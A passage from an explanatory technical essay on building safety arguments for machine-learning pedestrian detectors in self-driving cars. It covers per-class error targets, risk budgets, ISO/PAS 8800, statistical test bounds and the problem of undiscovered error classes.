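| Measured result | 96% (160 misses) | 97.6% (1,200 false alarms) |
| Run-time measure | Comparison with radar | Plausibility check |
| Required coverage DCₖ | 90% | 95% |
| Measured coverage OTₖ | 91.9% (147 caught) | 96% (1,152 discarded) |
| Errors left | 13 | 48 |

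The argument for the missed wheelchair users starts with the data. Burton traces poor generalisation to an incomplete specification and to the difficulty of supervising a model's training closely enough. He proposes a balanced training set, measured by how fully it covers a model of the operational design domain. The developers would therefore show that their images include manual and powered wheelchairs, seen from the front and the side, by day and at night. They would then show that the network detects at least 95 per cent of such people early enough for the car to stop, and that when the camera misses someone, the radar usually detects them in time. In the example, both sensors fail to detect 13 out of 4,000 people in time, or about one in 300.

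Radar is a useful check here because it doesn't depend on the camera images that the network failed to learn from. If the network detects at least 95 per cent of people and the radar catches at least 90 per cent of those it misses, at most one person in 200 goes unnoticed. Without the radar, the network's validation target would have to rise to 99.5 per cent to give the same protection.

The supposed cause of the false alarms is that the training images showed people at nearly every crossing, so the network learned to treat the stripes as a sign of a person. It now marks bollards as people. The developers add pictures of empty crossings to the training set. Burton suggests conceptual disentanglement as a metric, meaning how well the network separates one concept from another, here people from crossings. The developers then count false alarms on approaches with nobody in the way.

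The run-time check needs no second sensor. It can reject a box that implies an impossible height for a pedestrian, or one that moves or changes faster than a pedestrian could. It would probably catch a bollard 60 centimetres tall, but not a life-size advertising poster at a bus stop, which is the right height and stays as still as a waiting person might. If many of the 48 remaining false alarms came from posters, those false alarms should have their own class.

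A plausibility check can also discard a real person. A child doing a cartwheel, for example, may fail a test of normal shape and movement. This mistake doesn't appear in the false-alarm column, so the developers have to run the same check on pictures of real pedestrians and count anyone it discards as a miss.

### How a good filter buys fewer misses

A detector gives each possible pedestrian a score and reports only those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. Suppose the car may brake needlessly at most 10 times in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians.

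| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | False alarms | False alarms after a filter that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 200 | 10 |

Without a filter, only the highest threshold is acceptable, and the detector misses 45 people. The filter lets the designers use the lowest threshold, which reduces the misses to 8. Burton recommends this kind of trade when misses are more dangerous than false alarms and harder to catch at run time, provided the extra false alarms are sporadic. He adds that common benchmark scores, which combine both kinds of error in one figure, are of limited use for this choice.

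The gain disappears if the filter discards too many real pedestrians. Discarding one in 200 adds about 50 misses to the 8, which is worse than using the highest threshold with no filter. The filter's coverage may also change with the threshold, because the additional false alarms may look more or less like people than the original ones.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, makes a similar choice for a stop-sign detector. The developers train many candidate models, keep those that meet the requirements and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Hawkins wants them to consider what the vehicle would do after each error and to record their reasons. False detections can also be dangerous, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

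### What the "and" leaves out

The equations require every class to meet its targets, but they don't include a rule for choosing targets that together guarantee the acceptance criterion. Burton says only that the target values depend on the system's requirements, the nature of each property, and how the errors, causes and measures are related.

Suppose the system may have at most 10 hazardous failures per million encounters with pedestrians. On the hospital route, one encounter in 1,000 is with a wheelchair user. A detector that only just meets the targets of 95 per cent detection and 90 per cent coverage leaves 5 failures per million from this class. For another class, people half hidden behind parked cars, the developers require a stricter 99.5 per cent detection and the same 90 per cent coverage. This class still leaves 10 failures per million, because it accounts for one encounter in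 50. Together the two classes leave 15 failures per million, which exceeds the limit even though every condition on the left of equation 7 is true. The equations leave out exposure, meaning how often each kind of encounter occurs.

Joining the class claims with "and" can also be too strict. If the detector found 99.9 per cent of half-hidden people, that class would leave just 2 failures per million. The system could then detect only 94 per cent of wheelchair users and still meet its overall criterion, with 8 failures per million, although equation 7 would no longer support that conclusion. Whether wheelchair users should be less protected because other pedestrians are safer is a separate question, and a good reason to keep a minimum for each class. To avoid the excess strictness, developers can add up the residual failure rates of all the classes, but this requires exposure figures.

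### ISO/PAS 8800 and the requirement from outside

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), the main international guidance for carmakers, has the same gap. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with a causal model of errors specific to AI. The document gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too changeable for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. It does not cover hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle.

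Werling, Faller and colleagues object to this division of work in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025). The paper describes the framework behind a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, without the driver having to watch the road. They say ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It leaves that task to the older standards, but ISO 21448, they write, "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

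They think this matters less when a driver supervises. A lane-keeping aid with limited steering force might be allowed one failure every 1,000 hours, because the driver can usually correct it, and the manufacturer can check that rate with test drives. When no one is watching the road, the perception system has to be much more reliable, and checking it with test drives alone would require a large fleet and many years. BMW's approach was to quantify the uncertainties in each part of the system and its surroundings, then simulate many drives to estimate the total risk and find which uncertainties contribute most.

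The objection seems fair. ISO is entitled to leave vehicle risk to other standards, but a developer who follows all of them can still lack a number for the detector.

In Hawkins's stop-sign example, an analysis of the whole vehicle sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From that number, the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking, the engineers derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number, so readers can't check that 95 per cent follows from it. The requirement also allows both a harmless failure, losing each sign for a few frames, and a dangerous one, missing every twentieth sign entirely.

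The next step combines the requirements on misses, false detections and position into a single benchmark score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Hawkins acknowledges that the developers have to justify this threshold against all three requirements. A class-by-class argument would keep the three separate, because accurately positioned boxes don't compensate for a missed stop sign.

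### Going round the loop

ISO/PAS 8800 treats safety work as iterative. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises its safety analysis as finding the errors that could violate a requirement, analysing their causes and developing measures against them. ISO/PAS 8800 also classifies errors by their safety impact, so that developers can address the dangerous ones first.

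For the detector, a round of the loop might begin with the 13 wheelchair users whom both camera and radar missed. In 9 cases the person was still far away and the car would have passed well clear, so the engineers start with the other 4, who were directly ahead. All 4 were between parked vans, and the engineers suspect that the vans hid the wheels from the camera and confused the radar. They add training images of such scenes and lower the car's speed beside parked vans. Then they test again with new pictures, and revise the safety argument if the result supports it. The new test should also show if the vans were not the cause.

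The results of a round can also change the requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of software that checks whether a car is still inside its operational design domain. If the software's confidence falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and slows down. The developers compare the measured risk with a limit, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they might raise the confidence threshold to 0.85. This would make the car safer but less useful, because it would hand over to its driver more often. Burton expects many applications to lose some usefulness in this way, because no convincing safety argument will be possible until the developers restrict where the system operates or how often it is available.

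When the team developing the detector can't remove a weakness, Hawkins explains, they report it and the conditions that trigger it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers may have options that the detector's developers lack, such as a lower speed limit or a different route. ISO also calls for collecting data from the road after release, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and, where necessary, retraining and fresh approval.

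### Starting from the crash

A safety case doesn't have to be organised by error class. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), that starts with the probability that the vehicle crashes because of a perception error and breaks that probability down into error rates that a test can measure. The template's main advantage is that it supplies the arithmetic missing from Burton's equations.

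The top claim is that this crash probability stays below a bound γ. The developers then list the dangerous combinations of a driving situation and a sequence of perception errors, such as failing to see an oncoming car while turning left. Each combination i receives part of the total:

γ ≥ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ

Salay and colleagues call this a "risk budget". The term γ_res is set aside for combinations that nobody listed, which equation 7 doesn't provide for. The sum works because they define the combinations so that no drive belongs to two of them. Each share of the budget then has to cover a product:

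γᵢ ≥ (how often the situation occurs) × (how often the errors occur in it) × (how often they lead to a crash)

The developers can divide the error rate further by outside conditions, such as rain or crowding. Every step down to this level is deductive, so if the bounds at one level are true, the bound above them must be true as well. Only the lowest claims rely on induction, from test results and other evidence, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can focus on whether that evidence supports those claims.

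Salay and colleagues use the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour, with a laser-based detector that processes ten frames a second. The tracking software keeps the vehicle in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. They found by calculation and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts about five further frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used cautious rates of 6.7 and 11 per cent.

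They used these rates to calculate the chance of at least 14 misses during an approach, weighted it by how common crowded scenes are, and got about one in 10,000. Nearly nine-tenths of that came from crowded scenes, even though the measured miss rate was lower there, because having only 67 crowded frames made the allowance for sampling error very large. Collecting more of these frames was probably the most useful next step for the developers.

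The calculation assumed one such approach every 500 metres and counted every sequence of 14 misses as a crash, which gave a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. That sounds small, but at ten frames a second it allows about one crash in 126 hours of driving, so a bound needs a unit that people can picture. The figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit for an illustration.

The weak point is the assumption that each miss is independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues say that it fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 had such a shape, the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise to ten times the calculated bound. Error classes would help here because "unusual vehicles" would have a separate miss rate and a different formula for calculating the chance of a dangerous sequence from that rate. Salay and colleagues propose such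 separate formulas as future work.

So ISCaP can contain the class-by-class argument at the level where ISCaP divides up the error rate, though the fit is imperfect because the two methods sort the same misses differently. A detector may overlook wheelchair users at a crossing, on a left turn or in a car park, and ISCaP would put these misses in three different combinations. The developers would have to measure the miss rate for wheelchair users in each situation, or argue that it is the same in all of them.

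### Following the development process

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) organises the safety case by the order in which engineers do the work. Its method, AMLAS, has six stages: defining the scope, setting the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a ready-made argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for project details. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the developers go back to the requirements and the data.

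The best reason for this arrangement is that engineers collect the evidence while they still have it. Recording why somebody removed 300 pictures is easy on the same day and much harder two years later. The arrangement can also include problems that aren't error classes, such as leakage between training and test data, which belongs in the data stage. In a similar example from Hawkins's use case, the developers train a detector for British roads on pictures from Germany and have to remove the signs that don't exist in Britain.

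But a team could complete all six AMLAS stages and still have an unsafe product. It might not know how many wheelchair users its detector misses, for example, unless somebody had made that a requirement. The class-by-class argument therefore complements AMLAS. The team can set VTₖ and DCₖ for each class in the requirements stage, test the model against VTₖ in the verification stage, and examine the run-time checks in the deployment stage.

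*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises AMLAS because its evidence takes effort to produce, it focuses on the period before release, and it relies on manual work. The paper instead proposes three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment) and looks for gaps in each under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. These headings may well remind a team of something it forgot, such as the training of the people who label images. The method doesn't produce an error rate, so it too would need a class-by-class argument for the detector's performance.

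### Two standards of acceptable risk

A safety case can also split near the top into two claims about risk. One is that the system meets a numerical target, such as causing less harm than human drivers do. The other is that the developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that they have taken every further safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

The case for separating the claims is that they need different evidence. Nobody knows how many augmented images or how much tuning is enough, so setting a pass mark for each makes little sense. Under ALARP, the developers can continue until further effort brings hardly any improvement, and record that they did. The numerical claim then depends on an independent test of the finished detector, with a stated level of confidence. It doesn't require a complete list of the detector's weaknesses, which is an advantage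 over equation 7.

Dividing errors into classes still helps in arguing the numerical claim, since an overall failure rate can hide a rare weakness. It also helps with the ALARP claim, because "we did everything reasonable" is much easier to examine for one class at a time than as a general statement. For example, a reviewer can ask why the developers bought more night-time images but no pictures of wheelchair users.

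Both claims have to succeed. Suppose the developers have tried every reasonably practicable remedy and the car still fails to detect too many people outside the hospital. They may have satisfied ALARP, but the car has missed its numerical target and shouldn't drive on that street.

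## How can tests put a bound on each class?

A detector that finds 95 per cent of all pedestrians may find nearly every standing adult and miss most wheelchair users. UL, the organisation behind the standard UL 4600, warns that developers cannot assume such an overall figure holds for each group of road users. Proving a driverless car's overall failure rate would also take decades or centuries of test drives, because the rate must be so low. Developers can ease both problems by testing each class separately, but they then also need to know, for example, how often wheelchair users appear on the road.

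### Passing every test

Suppose the detector fails on a random encounter with probability p. If the encounters are independent, it gets through N of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The developers want a detector this bad to have only a small chance, at most α, of passing by luck:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

N ≥ −ln(α) / p

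At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3.0, so the developers need roughly 3/p tests. To claim that the detector fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. The 95 per cent confidence means that a detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters, or more often, has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing this test.

The same rule applies to distances. To support a claim that a car averages 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, the car has to cover about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. At 50 kilometres an hour, that would take one car 26 years of non-stop driving. Strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the count, because those kilometres tested the old version.

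Developers can allow for failures by running more tests. The factor of 3.0 rises to 4.7 if they allow one failure and to 6.3 if they allow two. They have to fix the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad detector.

When a sample is small, a result above the target may not be enough to show that the target is met. In the earlier example of a safety case for wheelchair users, the radar comparison caught 147 of the camera's 160 misses, or 91.9 per cent, against a required coverage of 90 per cent. With only 160 misses, the lower 95 per cent limit for that coverage is about 87 per cent, so the developers can't yet claim with 95 per cent confidence that the radar meets its target.

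ISO 21448 works through such a calculation for automatic emergency braking, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains each step. The hazard is a car that brakes for no reason. Developers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year, and require at least the resulting distance between needless brakings. They then use a Poisson model, which treats events as independent and equally likely on every kilometre, to calculate how far the test drives must go. Developers have to repeat the calculation for each hazardous behaviour. The paper also reviews the known ways of shortening the drives, and finds that all of them have gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

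For a camera, the more natural unit is the labelled picture. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimated how many pictures it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. The estimate started from the 3,046 people killed on German roads in 2019, about one for every 250 million kilometres driven.

| Quantity | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
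|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled pictures | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the acceptable risk left for perception | One half | One tenth |
| Labelled pictures needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

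Even in the favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year. They acknowledge that several of the factors are ad hoc, and counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of pictures to roughly a hundredth. Automatic labelling could also cut the cost per picture. But more than ten billion pictures would still be needed in the most favourable case, and Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that direct proof is largely infeasible. They then ask whether redundant networks could reduce the burden, which depends on how often the networks fail together.

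### What an average hides

The rule of 3/p bounds only the average failure rate, and the rate can vary widely between conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured this variation in YOLOv12, a current type of detector. They trained it on BDD100K, a large collection of driving pictures labelled with weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in the test pictures it found.

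| Condition | People in the pictures | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The counts include everyone in a picture, however far away, so they don't measure the rate of hazardous misses. But they do show that the overall average is a poor guide to performance in fog. Only 22 people, less than a thousandth of the total, appear in fog at dawn or dusk, and the average would hardly change if the detector had missed them all.

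CUBICS estimates a rate for each condition, then combines the rates according to how often each condition occurs. For people, this gives the same 65 per cent as pooling all the counts, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. Pooling treats all 24,650 sightings as equally informative, but the combined figure is only as certain as one from about 1,150 such sightings. The extra uncertainty comes from conditions with few pictures and from not knowing exactly how common each condition is.

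Herd and colleagues count the foggy scenes among situations where performance "appears adequate" but the evidence is thin, and they sensibly recommend restricting use in fog or collecting more data there. But "appears adequate" does not fit a detector that found only 5 of 22 people. If its true detection rate in fog were 65 per cent, it would find 5 or fewer people in less than one in 10,000 samples of that size, assuming the detections were independent. The sample is therefore strong evidence that the detector is weak in fog, although it is far too small to measure the detection rate precisely.

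Sometimes the weakness doesn't correspond to anything recorded about the picture. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues searched a pedestrian detector for parts of the network that respond to people's legs. These parts were active for 80 to 85 per cent of the pedestrians in 383 street pictures from Munich. When they masked the lower half of each person, the share fell to between 5 and 25 per cent. Counting hits and misses on partly hidden people would not have revealed this dependence, and test pictures that hide different parts of the body are needed to measure how much it affects detection.

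### Testing one condition at a time

Once the developers have named a triggering condition, they can test it directly. Let e be the probability that a random encounter involves the condition, and q the probability that the system fails when it does. The class then contributes e × q to the overall failure rate. If its share of the permitted total is r, the developers have to show that

q ≤ r / e

Putting this limit into the zero-failure formula gives

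N ≈ 3e / r

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is with a wheelchair user, and this class is allowed to cause at most one hazardous failure in 10 million encounters. The limit on q is then one in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users are enough. Testing with random encounters instead would require 3/r, or 30 million.

Those 30 million random encounters would include about 3,000 with wheelchair users, as many as in the directed test. The directed test is smaller only because it leaves out the other 29,997,000, which have no bearing on this class.

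The saving also depends on the condition being rare. An ordinary adult in clear view appears in a large share of encounters, so e is close to 1 and the formula again gives nearly 30 million tests for the same budget. The same is true of everything outside the listed conditions, including failures from causes nobody listed. Directed testing therefore works best for bounding known, rare and dangerous conditions. For common conditions, developers need to allocate a larger share of the budget or use evidence other than test counts.

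*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to ordinary software, such as an aircraft's terrain warning. The method divides the possible inputs into regions, bounds the probability and the failure rate of each region, and combines the results. It also includes a rule for settling regions by symbolic reasoning, without running the program. The gain is largest when failures are rare but concentrated in a few regions, which is also when error classes are most useful. A pedestrian detector can seldom benefit from the symbolic part, because there is no formal definition of a pedestrian.

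Rain, fog and darkness vary in degree, and testing every combination equally thoroughly would waste effort. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a way to choose which combinations to test. The method edits the weather in a fixed set of labelled road scenes, measures the vehicle detector's F1 score, and fits a statistical model to the results. It then chooses the next test that should best show which combinations meet the minimum score. Most of the uncertainty that matters is near the boundary between passing and failing combinations, where a small error can turn a pass into a fail. Because the boundary is estimated from a fitted model and edited images, it is more useful for deciding where to test than as a substitute for the 3,000 encounters. F1 also combines misses and false alarms into a single number.

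### What the shorter test takes for granted

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimate of e. If wheelchair users make up one encounter in 2,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, a system that only just passes the directed test will cause five times as many failures as its budget allows. The 3,000 tests cannot reveal this error because they include only wheelchair users.

Developers can allow for the uncertainty by using a cautious value of e. Suppose they observe 200,000 random encounters and count 20 wheelchair users. The best estimate of e is one in 10,000, but the upper 95 per cent limit is about 1.45 in 10,000, which raises the number of directed tests from 3,000 to about 4,400. The extra tests are usually worthwhile because counting people is much easier than waiting for the detector to fail. The count has to come from the streets where the car will drive, because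 the share of wheelchair users can vary widely between routes. On the hospital route in the earlier example, it was ten times the usual share.

Recording the wrong condition can distort the estimates more. CUBICS adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each count, and so estimates the detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk at 25 per cent. Wrongly recording 1 per cent of the clear-day sightings as foggy would double that estimate to about 50 per cent, because 42 easy cases would outnumber the 22 hard ones. When Herd and colleagues simulated such errors, the estimates for rare conditions were the most sensitive to them.

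The directed tests must also resemble the encounters they stand for. Developers would learn little about wet evenings between parked vans from tests with three thousand wheelchair users on dry tracks. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues distinguish testing to find as many failures as possible from testing to estimate how often failures occur in use. A team that hunts for the hardest wheelchair scenes will learn a lot about its detector, but the failure rate on those scenes is not q.

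Some tests of complete vehicles are deliberately designed without regard to how often each situation occurs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) spreads its cases across each driving scenario according to risk, leaves out those where a collision is unavoidable, and calculates the smallest number of cases needed for a chosen confidence. A vehicle that passes them all is certified, at that confidence, to avoid collision in a given proportion of situations. This is useful evidence of competence in a scenario such as turning left, but converting it into a failure rate per journey would still require knowing how often the remaining situations occur.

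Independence is hard to secure. At twenty pictures a second, 3,000 pictures could come from two and a half minutes of film of the same man in the same wheelchair, and would then amount to something closer to one test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a similar problem in published work on simulated driving. In one set of reported failure scenarios, only 4 were distinct, while 48 others differed from them only in objects that had no bearing on how the car should drive.

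In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how much the choice of unit can matter. They worked with detectors that find cars by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Each detector rejects its own uncertain detections, and they set the rejection threshold to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. They then asked whether a threshold chosen under one condition still kept that share below the limit under another. The possible answers were yes, no, and not enough data.

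When each frame counted as an independent test, several thresholds failed after the move from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. But frames from one continuous recording resemble each other, so they are not independent. When each recording counted as one test instead, neither of the two datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough recordings to show that any target limit was met. Both are standard research datasets, so a developer who relies on public data will probably face the same shortage.

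The study also found that in rain, a common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections didn't fall, even though the threshold no longer met its limit. A developer who watched only that measure would have missed the failure. The thresholds that did meet the limit after a move rejected most of the correct detections. Because a detector can avoid wrong detections by reporting nothing, Patel and Jung report each success with the share of correct detections that remain.

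### Several bounds at once

A class-by-class argument depends on all its bounds being true. Suppose the developers test five classes, each at 95 per cent confidence. In each test, a class that exceeds its limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If all five classes exceed their limits, the chance that at least one passes can reach 25 per cent, or 23 per cent if the tests are independent. The developers therefore cannot claim 95 per cent confidence in the whole argument.

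The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5 per cent among the classes. With 1 per cent each, every bound needs 99 per cent confidence, and the factor −ln(α) rises from 3.0 to 4.6. The wheelchair class then needs 4,600 failure-free encounters instead of 3,000. This works even when the tests are related, for instance because the same test car collected all the pictures.

The factor grows slowly, to 6.0 for 20 classes and 7.6 for 100. The number of test sets grows much faster because every class needs its own, so splitting a class always adds testing. If the developers also have to estimate e for each of the five classes, ten bounds must hold at once and the factor is 5.3.

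How the developers divide the failure budget between classes can matter more than the confidence factor. The table shows this for two classes, one that occurs in 1 in 10,000 encounters and one that occurs in 1 in 100, with a joint budget of 2 failures in 10 million encounters. The factor is kept at 3.0 for simplicity.

| Rarer class's share : commoner class's share | Tests needed in total | Failure rate allowed for the rarer group, compared with the commoner one |
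|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 303,000 | 100 times as high |
| 1 : 10 | 182,000 | 10 times as high |
| 1 : 100 | 303,000 | The same |

The total is smallest when each share is proportional to the square root of e, which here means one to ten. Equal shares require more tests and leave the rarer group worse protected. Giving both groups the same protection per encounter takes another 121,000 tests, and a company that chooses the division with fewer tests should say so in the safety case.

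### Doubtful labels and doubtful pictures

The calculations so far have assumed that every test result is valid. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* separates statistical confidence, which improves with more data, from the validity of the evidence, which may not. For example, adding more pictures with the same labelling mistakes would increase statistical confidence without making the evidence more valid.

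Some safety engineers express both kinds of doubt in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus with an explicit place for "don't know". An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a set of tests, they are

belief = passes / (passes + failures + 2)

disbelief = failures / (passes + failures + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (passes + failures + 2)

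The 2 stands for one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so an opinion with no evidence is all uncertainty. The expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. An opinion also corresponds to a probability curve, which gives a 95 per cent interval. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) uses the lower end of that interval to judge how far to trust a claim.

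*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) combines such opinions to judge how confident one can be that a machine-learning function meets its safety requirements. In an invented example, a detector finds 39,800 pedestrians and misses 200, so its recall, the share of objects found, is 99.5 per cent. Belief is 0.99495, disbelief is 0.00500 and uncertainty is 0.00005, so the interval runs from about 99.4 to 99.6 per cent. This is well above the target of 98 per cent, so on these numbers alone the detector passes.

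Small doubts about whether the labels are correct, or whether the pictures represent the road, can overturn that result. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use a discounting rule that multiplies belief and disbelief by trust in the evidence and adds the remainder to uncertainty. For example, a trust of 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the pictures gives a combined trust of 0.985. Belief falls to 0.980, disbelief falls to 0.005, and uncertainty rises to 0.015. The expected recall is then belief plus half the uncertainty (0.980 + 0.0075), or 98.76 per cent when calculated from unrounded values.

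The interval changes far more than the average. An uncertainty of 0.015 corresponds to only about 130 tests, so the discount in effect discards nearly all of the 40,000 tests. With these trust values, the lower limit falls to about 96 per cent, below the target.

Herd and Burton found a similar effect with a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98 per cent. Allowing for the small sample alone put the lower limit at 95.6 per cent, and doubts about the network's confidence scores reduced it to 94 per cent. They then varied how much of the planned driving conditions the test pictures covered. The lower limit was 91 per cent at 99 per cent coverage and 70 per cent at 90 per cent coverage. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) similarly added uncertainty to its assessment of a cone detector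 with 2,334 hits and 106 misses, to allow for possible gaps in the developers' knowledge of the dataset.

These lower limits are hard to interpret. The zero-failure test has a known chance of passing a bad detector, but a trust value such as 0.99 is often someone's judgement, and the rule treats whatever falls into uncertainty as equally likely to be a pass or a failure before any evidence. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to show how well the resulting curves match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the limits are probably best read as a warning that the evidence is weaker than its sample size suggests.

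A simpler method is to assume the worst wherever there is doubt. For labels, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes assuming that a wrong label hides a real failure. This is pessimistic but reasonable, since the cases that people find hard to label are often the ones that a network gets wrong. Under this assumption, no class can have a bound below its rate of labelling errors. The directed test for wheelchair users could not establish its limit of one failure in 1,000 if one label in 500 were wrong.

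In the example with 40,000 tests, this approach expresses the two doubts as rates: 0.5 per cent of labels hide a failure, and 1 per cent of encounters on the road resemble nothing in the test set and all end in failure. Allowing only for sampling error, recall is at least 99.43 per cent. Subtracting the labelling errors lowers this bound to 98.93 per cent, and allowing for the unfamiliar encounters lowers it to 97.94 per cent. The detector still misses its target, but by a few hundredths of a percentage point rather than two points. Testing ten times as many pictures would raise the bound only to 97.99 per cent, while halving the labelling errors would raise it to 98.19 per cent, enough for the detector to pass.

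## How can one tell whether a class has been missed?

The bounds in a class-by-class argument cover only the classes on the list. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector have bounded six classes at a combined 8 hazardous failures per million encounters, against a limit of 10. Nobody has thought of people lying in the road, such as a cyclist who has just fallen. They make up one encounter in 100,000, and the system fails to detect half of them, which adds 5 failures per million. The true total is 13, but the detector still passes the tests for every listed class. The radar comparison might catch some of these people if the developers adjusted it, but nobody has measured that, so the safety case can't count it.

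A test with random encounters would include the fallen cyclists. But it would take several million encounters to distinguish a rate of 13 failures per million from a rate of 10, and you can't tell from an overall count which class is missing from the list.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. An adult crossing in clear daylight is a known, safe scenario. The wheelchair user between parked vans became a known, unsafe one when the developers tested for him. The fallen cyclist is unknown and unsafe, and scenes that nobody thought of but the car would handle well are unknown and safe. Developers want to shrink both unsafe groups. They can measure the known group with directed tests, but they need a search or a statistical argument for the unknown group. Discovering a scenario makes it known, and a successful remedy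 makes it safe, but a software update can make it unsafe again without anyone noticing.

### Searching before release

Developers usually begin with a structured description of the operational design domain, which lists factors such as the weather or the kind of road user, and the values each can take. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) names the classification tree method, which carmakers use extensively to choose test cases from such a description. Five factors with six, five, five, four and three values give 1,800 combinations. Testing every pair of values takes at least 30 tests, but those tests may not include a wheelchair user between parked vans in the rain, which combines three values. Testing every combination of three values takes at least 150 tests.

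The description shows which combinations have no test, but it doesn't show when a value is missing. If "lying down" isn't among the postures, the developers can test all 1,800 combinations without including a fallen cyclist. The 2026 paper accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, and argues that complex domains need models more general than trees.

A search in simulation can find combinations that no engineer would have picked. The search program changes a scene slightly, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats this thousands of times. It might show that the detector fails when the sun is low behind a half-hidden person. But it can test only scenes the simulator can depict, so if the simulated people can't lie down, it won't find the fallen cyclist either.

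Expert review can supply the missing values. A paramedic or a traffic police officer would probably be quick to mention people lying in the road, whereas camera engineers might not mention them. A review that finds no more missing values therefore shows only that those reviewers could think of none.

### Causal models of the environment

A list of factors leaves out how one factor affects another. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a causal model of the environment that includes these effects. The model combines cause-and-effect links, probabilities and fixed rules to describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely, in a form a computer can check.

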